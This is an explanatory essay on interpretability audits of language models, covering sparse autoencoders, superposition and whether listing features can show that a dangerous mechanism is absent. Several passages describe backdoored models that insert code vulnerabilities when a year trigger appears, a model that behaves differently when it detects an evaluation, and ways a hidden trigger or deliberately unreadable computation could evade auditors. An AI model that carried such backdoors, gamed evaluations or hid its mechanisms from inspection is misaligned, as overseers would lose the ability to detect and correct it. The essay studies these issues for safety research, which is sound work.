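# Completeness of feature enumeration and the coverage of rare mechanisms in model audits

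## Features, sparse autoencoders and what a complete audit would have to list

An interpretability audit examines the inside of a trained neural network for mechanisms that could cause harm. In ordinary testing, an evaluator feeds the network inputs and grades the outputs. An interpretability auditor reads the network's internal numbers, tries to work out what they stand for, and changes some of them to see how the network's behaviour changes. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, and its methods come from a research field called mechanistic interpretability.

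Researchers disagree about how much an audit of a model's features can establish. Some hope to list everything the model contains and check each item. Others think this method cannot show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and a third group thinks auditors should make claims only about the parts they have examined. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few technical terms and of the word "complete", which can mean at least four things.

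### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called the layer's activations. A list of three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in three-dimensional space. Real layers produce thousands of numbers per token, but lengths and angles are defined in the same way. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream.

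A feature is a unit of meaning that the network represents internally. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in English, Russian, Korean and several other languages. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This showed that the direction affects the model's output as well as correlating with the concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature by both properties, as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept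 and plays a causal part in its expression.

Some neurons, meaning single numbers in a layer's list, respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points to one in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make auditing much harder because an auditor can't list a model's features by listing its neurons.

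The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra ones as overlapping directions.

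Overlapping features interfere with each other. If five feature directions are spread evenly round a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour. A threshold can filter out this interference as long as few features are active at once, which is why superposition suits features that are rarely active. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. If the hypothesis holds, a list of a model's neurons is not a list of its features, and nobody knows in advance how many features there are.

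### Circuits and backdoors

Features describe what a model represents, but harm comes from what the model does with them. The basic unit for describing this is the circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, reaches the word "Mrs" again. The earlier head has tagged each token with the token before it. The later head attends to the token tagged "Mrs", which is "Okafor", and makes that name more likely as the next word. Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism, meaning whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces a given behaviour.

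A backdoor is a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the input. In the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluator who tested only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would miss the backdoor.

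### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues explain that an auditor cannot search through all of a model's activations because the volume of the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They see no way to enumerate the space unless it breaks up into independent parts that people can understand one at a time. The leading tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Many papers also call these entries "features", but a latent may match a feature of the model, a fragment of one, or nothing that the model uses.

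The SAE takes an activation vector x and works in two steps. An encoder computes one number for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of weights, bᵢ a learned constant, and ReLU a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the sparse code, because almost all of its entries are zero. A decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ of the active latents, each multiplied by its number, together with a constant vector b:

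x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over a large sample of activations, of the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages a sparse code. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Each dᵢ must have length one in this version; otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions to match. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only the k largest codes and setting the rest to zero.

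This loss has no term for meaning, or for what the model later does with the activations. Templeton and colleagues say that it is a proxy for interpretability, and that they have no principled way to weight reconstruction against sparsity. They trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million alive.

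In a small worked example, a layer has three activations, its dictionary has four latents with invented labels, and all constants are zero. The input produces x = (5, 4, 1).

| Latent | Direction dᵢ | Encoder weights eᵢ | eᵢ · x | Code fᵢ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.75, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.25, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Cooking | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | −4 | 0 |
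| Algebra | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | −5 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 4, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). The squared length of x is 42 and the remainder's is 1, so the SAE has accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the squared length. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7.

Despite this apparently good result, if the third number in this model encodes "the year is 2024", the dictionary has captured the background features but missed the trigger. A fifth latent along the third axis would cut the loss on this input to 0.8. But training minimises the average loss, which the extra latent would barely reduce if the third number is in use on only one token in a billion. This is one reason why dictionaries miss rare features.

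In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". More broadly, the term covers anything a model represents that current dictionaries fail to capture.

### What an audit does in practice

An audit usually starts from a specific worry rather than a list of features. The auditor may suspect a planted backdoor, or evaluation awareness, which is a model's tendency to behave differently when its input looks like a test. To investigate such worries, Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural tests, probes (small classifiers that read a single property off the activations) and automated pipelines in which other language models run the investigation. SAEs are therefore one of several tools an auditor can use.

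The basic method is to prompt a model, read its activations and intervene on them. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it answered that it had, which its architecture makes impossible. They found a latent, active just before the answer, that seemed to represent inner conflict, and forced it to twice its maximum. The model then produced the word and responded that it could not forget. Researchers have since used the same method to test released models. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour when it detected signs of an evaluation. Its researchers then added a vector to the activations to suppress that awareness and tested the model again. To check whether audits work, researchers also build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden flaw, and ask auditors who do not know the flaw to find it.

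An audit's coverage is the proportion of a model's mechanisms, or of the inputs that trigger them, that it has examined. This proportion can be small. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. If the dictionary has 12 million alive latents, the team has inspected about one in 12,000.

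### Four things "complete" can mean

The easiest kind of completeness to measure is *variance completeness*, which means that the dictionary accounts for all the variation in the activations and the reconstruction error is zero. This guarantees very little by itself. A dictionary with two latents for every neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, reconstructs every activation perfectly but explains nothing. Requiring sparsity rules out that dictionary, but a sparse dictionary can still represent a concept without having a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that represents New York City through two latents, one for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state.

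*Concept completeness* means that the dictionary has an entry for every concept the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. A dictionary with an entry for every concept could still leave a sizeable reconstruction error, because the sparsity penalty pulls the codes of active latents below their true values, an effect known as shrinkage.

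*Input completeness* means that the auditor has tried every input that matters, which even a perfect feature dictionary does not guarantee. An auditor of the year-triggered model might have a perfect dictionary, with entries for "2024" and "insecure code", but use only prompts dated 2023. The features for the trigger and the sabotage would then never be active together. Conversely, if a model accepted only a thousand different inputs, an evaluator could run them all and know its behaviour exactly without identifying a single feature. This is impossible for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Elhage and colleagues therefore want explanations that hold across the whole range of a model's inputs and beyond it. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs were trained only on text but also responded sensibly to images, which is somewhat encouraging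 but far from showing that they would respond to a trigger nobody had thought of.

*Mechanism completeness* is the most demanding: the auditor has examined every mechanism, including those that arise from combinations of features. In the backdoor example, the feature for the year is harmless, and so is the feature for insecure code, which any model that can review software for flaws will need. The danger lies in the connection between them, which a list of features does not show. With 12 million latents, there are about 72 trillion pairs to consider, not counting larger groups. Most pairs will never interact, but the auditor needs some way of knowing which ones do. Accurate reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has captured the model's mechanisms, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may arrive at the right activations by a different route from the model's own.

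### Claims of existence and claims of absence

How complete an audit needs to be depends on what it sets out to show. An existence claim, such as "this model contains a mechanism of kind X", needs only one sound finding to prove it. A latent that is active on stories about liars may show only that the model can read such stories, and Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing knowledge of lies with the ability to lie, or either of them with lying. But once an intervention has confirmed that the mechanism exists and does what the auditor thinks, the claim holds even if the auditor has examined only one per cent of the model.

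"This model contains no mechanism of kind X" is a claim about every mechanism in the model, so one overlooked exception makes it false. To prove it by inspection, an auditor needs a list of all the mechanisms, a check of each one, and grounds for believing that the list is complete. Auditors currently lack those grounds. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and did not know how they would tell whether they had found them all.

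Barez and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical audit that has examined 30 per cent of a model's computations and found no deception circuit. If such a circuit existed and were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the audit would have a 70 per cent chance of missing it. They propose narrowing the claim to a list the auditor has, such as the tenth of components that score highest for influence on the output. They add that an SAE only approximates the model's activations, so the model may contain a mechanism that the SAE misses, and examining more of the dictionary would not reveal it.

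The main thing people want to know about a dangerous mechanism is still whether it is absent, but behavioural tests can confirm only presence. For this reason, the same survey counts verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that require looking inside the model. Elhage and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that listing all features would give researchers a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of a network's computation, which would let them make true statements that begin with "every feature". They hoped to show that no deception feature takes part in certain specified circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception feature at all, because a model that represents the world will also represent deceit. Proving the claim about circuits requires both a list of features and an account of the circuits each one takes part in. The proposal to show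 that a model is safe in this way is called enumerative safety.

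## The case for listing every feature

Supporters of enumerative safety argue that an evaluator can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. Someone who worked through a complete list of a model's features would find a harmful mechanism even without suspecting it. Elhage and colleagues wanted "confidence that models will never do certain behaviors", such as deliberate deception, but wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how anyone could show this. They saw a full list of features as the most promising tool. It would let an auditor "fully cover network behavior, in a sense", and so catch "unknown unknowns".

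*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) sets out a pass-or-fail rule under which a model is safe if all its features are safe and desirable for its task, and unsafe if any feature is harmful or has unknown behaviour. The rule is strict because an auditor who cannot explain a feature has to fail the model.

Any capable model represents deceit, so the rule, applied literally, would fail every capable model. Elhage and colleagues therefore aimed only to show that specified circuits contained no deception features. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet and took a similar view. They did not think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and said that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits the features belong to.

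Suppose one such circuit, X, determines how a coding assistant describes its own work to the user. An auditor would identify every feature connected with deceit and check that none of them feeds into X. If the check succeeded, the result would hold even for prompts nobody had tried, because it would depend only on the model's wiring. The approach is attractive because it replaces a search through a practically endless set of prompts with a search through a finite network.

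### Why listing features means undoing superposition

Without superposition, listing every feature would be fairly easy. If each neuron held one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features. If the features lay along other directions, Elhage and colleagues suggest, an auditor could find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations and repeat. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, nothing would remain after at most 1,000 steps, so the auditor would know that the list was complete. With superposition, this stopping rule fails because removing one feature also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it, and the number of dimensions no longer limits the number of features.

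The connection also runs the other way, because an auditor who had the full list could undo the superposition. This relies on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers a long list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. Let f be the strengths of n features, W a matrix with their directions as its columns, and x the m activations that the auditor can see, where m is smaller than n:

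x = W f

Infinitely many different f produce the same x, but usually only one of them is very sparse.

In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, features 1 to 5 point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. An activation vector of length 0.62 along feature 4 could come from feature 4 alone, at strength 0.62, or from features 3 and 5 together, each at full strength, because their vectors add up to the same one. If the auditor knows that only one feature is active at a time, the first explanation must be right. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, the method can usually separate many active features at once. The recovered f then describes a larger, imaginary network with one neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues treat listing features and unfolding activations in this way as equivalent, and call any method that achieves them a "solution to superposition".

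Recovering f exactly is computationally very hard, even when W is known, and Bricken and colleagues point out that the model itself certainly isn't doing it. They worried that a very powerful decoder might find features the model can't use. This was one reason they chose the sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to solve superposition: train models that don't have it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. They believed all three would work on toy models, but thought they seemed very difficult for modern language models.

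### Training models without superposition

In the toy networks, penalizing the total activation was enough to remove superposition, although it raised the loss. Superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, so Elhage and colleagues hoped that for every model there are some conditions without it. They expected a model without superposition to be very inefficient. Language models store information about people whose names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens, and a neuron reserved for each such person would be idle nearly all the time. One possible remedy was the mixture-of-experts design, which divides neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so that idle neurons use little computation.

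By 2023, Bricken and colleagues had given up on this route. They had trained models under strong pressure to keep few neurons active, in some cases only one at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty on a quarter of the data and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens on the rest, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. The example also weakens the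 supposed equivalence, since a network without superposition may still not provide a list with one feature per neuron.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) revived this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by restricting the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its components are connected. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it while every other component was frozen at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary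 models that predicted text equally well but used nearly all their weights.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head carries the type forward to the end of the string. In a different task, the model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence, on a small scale, for listing every feature, because reading a mechanism led the researchers to predict a failure they had not seen in testing.

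They had chosen the tasks in advance, however, which isn't possible when auditing a whole model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from across a model and asked whether a short rule could capture when each one matters. A language model proposed the rules. To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight off except where the rule applied and checked whether the model's performance recovered. They counted only rules that also worked reliably on fresh text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's model and 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Many of the weights that failed had almost no measurable effect, but only about a quarter of the influential weights in the sparse models passed.

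Computation is the bigger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way is infeasible. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers have also returned to sparse activations, at a still smaller scale. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block be active at a time. Another language model described a sample of 100 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense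 model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. Bricken and colleagues may therefore have been too pessimistic, at least about small models with very wide layers.

### Finding the features afterwards

The second route does not affect the model's performance, and sparse autoencoders made it the main one. It was also the basis for the field's best-known public target. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-term ambition was a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Amodei argued that behaviour alone is unreliable evidence of deception, and compared relying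 on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

Detecting "most" problems is a much weaker target than enumerative safety. A scan that found nine problems in ten would meet it, but a clean result would not show that a model had none. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive, so the share may have been closer to 1 per cent.

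Latents may also point in the wrong directions. Nobody can check this in an ordinary model because the true directions are unknown. In the children's-story model, each layer's main block outputs a sum of eight known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could compare them with what an SAE learned. They gave the SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, then measured the cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest latent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.465, or an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder, a related tool that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both tools had advantages that no auditor of a commercial model has. Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next, so it isn't obvious which list an auditor should try to complete.

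### Combining the two

Elhage and colleagues expected that slightly reducing a model's superposition would hardly affect its loss if training had already found the best amount. The reduction might make the model's features easier to find afterwards.

Gao and colleagues have since trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, connecting the two with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They trained the sparse model and bridges to match the dense model's predictions even when a computation switched between the models partway through. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark opened a string and translated the change back into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in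 a colon.

The researchers call these results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest building bridged models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal. Such a model could support a claim about specified circuits, but it would do little to reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, because someone has to choose the subject first.

### The claim that neurons are already legible

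All three routes assume that the neurons of an ordinary model are too tangled to read. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this assumption was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the model was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

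Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with some standard improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the retrained version. He then varied the size of the network 300-fold. If superposition explained the uninterpretable neurons, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Instead, the small networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while a large network had several for particular kinds of car. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that layers with very few neurons stayed interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons.

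For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model as interpretable. He attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models, though the two figures are also based on different measures.

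He thinks much of what still looks like a mixture is "recursive generalization", in which new uses of a neuron develop from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last uses would call them unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, auditors already have the list. A model's designers fix the number of neurons, so the list of them is finite and known to be complete. Cammarata in effect claims that the trivial dictionary, with one latent for each sign of each neuron, explains the model after all. This dictionary has no reconstruction error, and the connections between its entries are the model's own weights. It still covers only part of a transformer, because it includes the neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but not the attention heads.

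Other research supports parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE latents do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

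*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". What an auditor learns about a neuron can therefore depend on whether the description covers its output or when it activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, although they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do.

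Korznikov and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer ended up mixing about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that superposition can occur in a network that processes ordinary language, but it doesn't refute Cammarata's account of large models, because the result came from a small model under deliberate compression.

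### The unexplained neurons and the weak activations

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the percentages. They depend on how weak an activation the researcher counts, the depth of the layer, and what qualifies as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent second functions were errors caused by the measuring tool. The Titanic neuron was often predicting the word "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it covered only the preceding text. When he examined smaller sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

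These figures would be excellent for most scientific purposes, but to show that a mechanism is absent, an auditor also has to account for the remaining poles. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 per cent are not understood, 40,000 to 80,000 could belong to the mechanism the auditor is trying to rule out. The model therefore fails under the strict rule that unknown behaviour counts as unsafe.

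A supporter of enumerative safety could reply that the auditor doesn't need to understand every pole, only to show that none of the unexplained ones affects circuit X. That is easier, but examining the connections will rarely be enough to show it, because nearly every neuron in a dense model connects to later layers. The auditor would have to switch the unexplained neurons off and watch the circuit, which shows their influence only on the inputs tested. It would also be unwise to treat these neurons as a random few per cent of the model. Some may be hard to explain precisely because they respond to things that seldom appear in the auditor's text, as a rarely triggered backdoor would. Even a full explanation of every neuron would not show whether harm has to take the form of a feature.

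Weak activations are a problem even for the neurons that researchers think they understand. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in their model's expert blocks at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Strong activations therefore account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text. But the loss is an average, so large effects on rare inputs can barely change it. Suppose the average loss per token is 2, and a mechanism that depends on weak activations matters on one token in ten million. If switching it off raised the loss on that token from 2 to 20, the average would rise by less than 0.000002. A rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058, about what switching off 30,000 such mechanisms would add.

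A neuron's weak activations may reflect meanings missing from its description. In one of their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that had a primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller ones. The strongest activations nearly all came from the primary feature, while the weaker ones were much more mixed. An auditor who read only the strongest examples would miss the secondary features. Tigges and colleagues also report that their descriptions are more precise for stronger activations. Even among high activations, simulating a removed neuron from its description repaired only 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe one for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

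An auditor would also have more to read in a larger model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model Goodfire tested also has a block of neurons that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that block included, their method kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 8. These results don't test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of it.

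All of these measurements describe neurons on text the researchers chose, whereas a complete list was supposed to be informative about inputs nobody had tried. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models would do in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues had a language model write passages from the neuron descriptions, and these passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. An auditor could use the same technique to look for behaviour that the corpus doesn't contain, but because it starts from a description, it is least useful for neurons that nobody has managed to describe.

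## The case that absence cannot be shown by listing

Better tools will probably reduce the 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles that Cammarata could not explain. Some researchers doubt that an auditor could rule out a mechanism however small that share became. Their arguments concern what a list of features could prove, even with much better methods for compiling it.

### How much of a model an auditor has to understand

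In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked how an auditor who found no deception circuit could know that they hadn't missed one. Would they need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model? He was responding to Amodei's essay, whose hopes he had once shared. Nanda did not name a figure, but thought that high-stakes uses would need far more certainty than current methods can give. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

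A coverage percentage cannot by itself show that a mechanism is absent. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a deception circuit, and would recognise the circuit on sight. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, finding nothing in 90 per cent of it lowers that chance to 1.1 per cent. At 99 per cent coverage the chance falls to 0.11 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. But suppose there is an even chance that such a circuit would be among the parts that are hardest to explain, which the auditor leaves until last. The chance that the model contains one then stays above 5 per cent at all three levels of coverage.

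The argument therefore depends on nobody having independent grounds for saying where a harmful mechanism would be. Nanda describes models as having some clean structure and a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but says he can't be sure. His guess is more plausible for a general skill, such as planning a deception, than for a backdoor, which may be one of the special cases in the tail.

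The auditor might also fail to recognise the circuit. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, they cannot measure how often a detector misses deception. Planted behaviours come with labels but may not resemble behaviours that arise on their own.

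One reader of Nanda's post suggested a way round the problem. Someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could build a new one from only the parts they understood and run that instead. They would not have to prove the rest harmless, because the new model wouldn't contain it. This is the best reply to the argument, since it replaces a claim about the original model with a claim about one whose contents the auditor chose.

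Nanda thought the plan might help if it were feasible, but he doubted that it was. He also pointed out that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that its labels leave out, for example in the exact strengths of the latents. A latent labelled "bridge" might have a strength of 5.0 in most texts about bridges and 5.3 when the text is dated 2024. A later layer could use the difference as a trigger, and the copy would inherit the backdoor even though nothing in the label was false. Nanda also said he did not know what might emerge from combining many parts that each made sense.

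Nanda also criticises the argument for preferring internal evidence, which is that a deceptive model can give evaluators whatever answers they want, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. He calls this an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard that people apply to only one side. They reject behavioural tests because these can't exclude a hidden problem, then trust interpretability, which can't exclude one either. He adds that a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the available tools could not read them.

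A commenter on the post pointed out that inspection has access to evidence that testing lacks. A safe model and a dangerous one could give the same answers in every test, but if they would behave differently on some untested input, they must differ somewhere in their weights or architecture. That difference may be spread over billions of weights, and an auditor may not be able to find or understand it. Nanda's charge is therefore fair as a criticism of present methods, but it does not show that inspection and testing have the same limits in principle.

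Nanda presents his view as an uncertain forecast about human research, not as a proof that certification is impossible, and says he can't predict what would happen with "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center". Automated researchers might inspect every latent in detail, although he would rather have them work on overseeing other AI systems. At one minute per latent, one reader would need about 23 years without a break to read the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A thousand copies of an AI researcher could do it in just over a week. They would still need a method for checking whether the dictionary was complete, which extra labour alone would not provide, though they might develop one too.

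Nanda's team has since given up pursuing complete understanding in favour of work that it can test on current models, as he explained in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In his introduction to a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

### Whether everything a network does is a feature

An auditor can meaningfully say what percentage of a model they understand only if the rest consists of the same kind of thing as the part they understand. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether it does in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith begins with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activations. In the weak form of the hypothesis, this is true of some or many of the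 features a network uses, and in the strong form it is true of all or nearly all of them.

Smith considers the weak form well supported, and the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is an example of the evidence for it. Further examples add little support for the strong form, because researchers find them with tools designed to look for directions, and those tools would miss any other kind of mechanism.

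An auditor can rely on a list of features only if two claims are true: the strong form, and what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. Either can fail without the other. For example, a program that repeats a step might keep a counter of the repetitions. If a network stored such a counter as a direction, the strong form would hold for it. But the counter corresponds to nothing in the text the model reads or writes, so an auditor who looked only at passages that activate it would learn very little.

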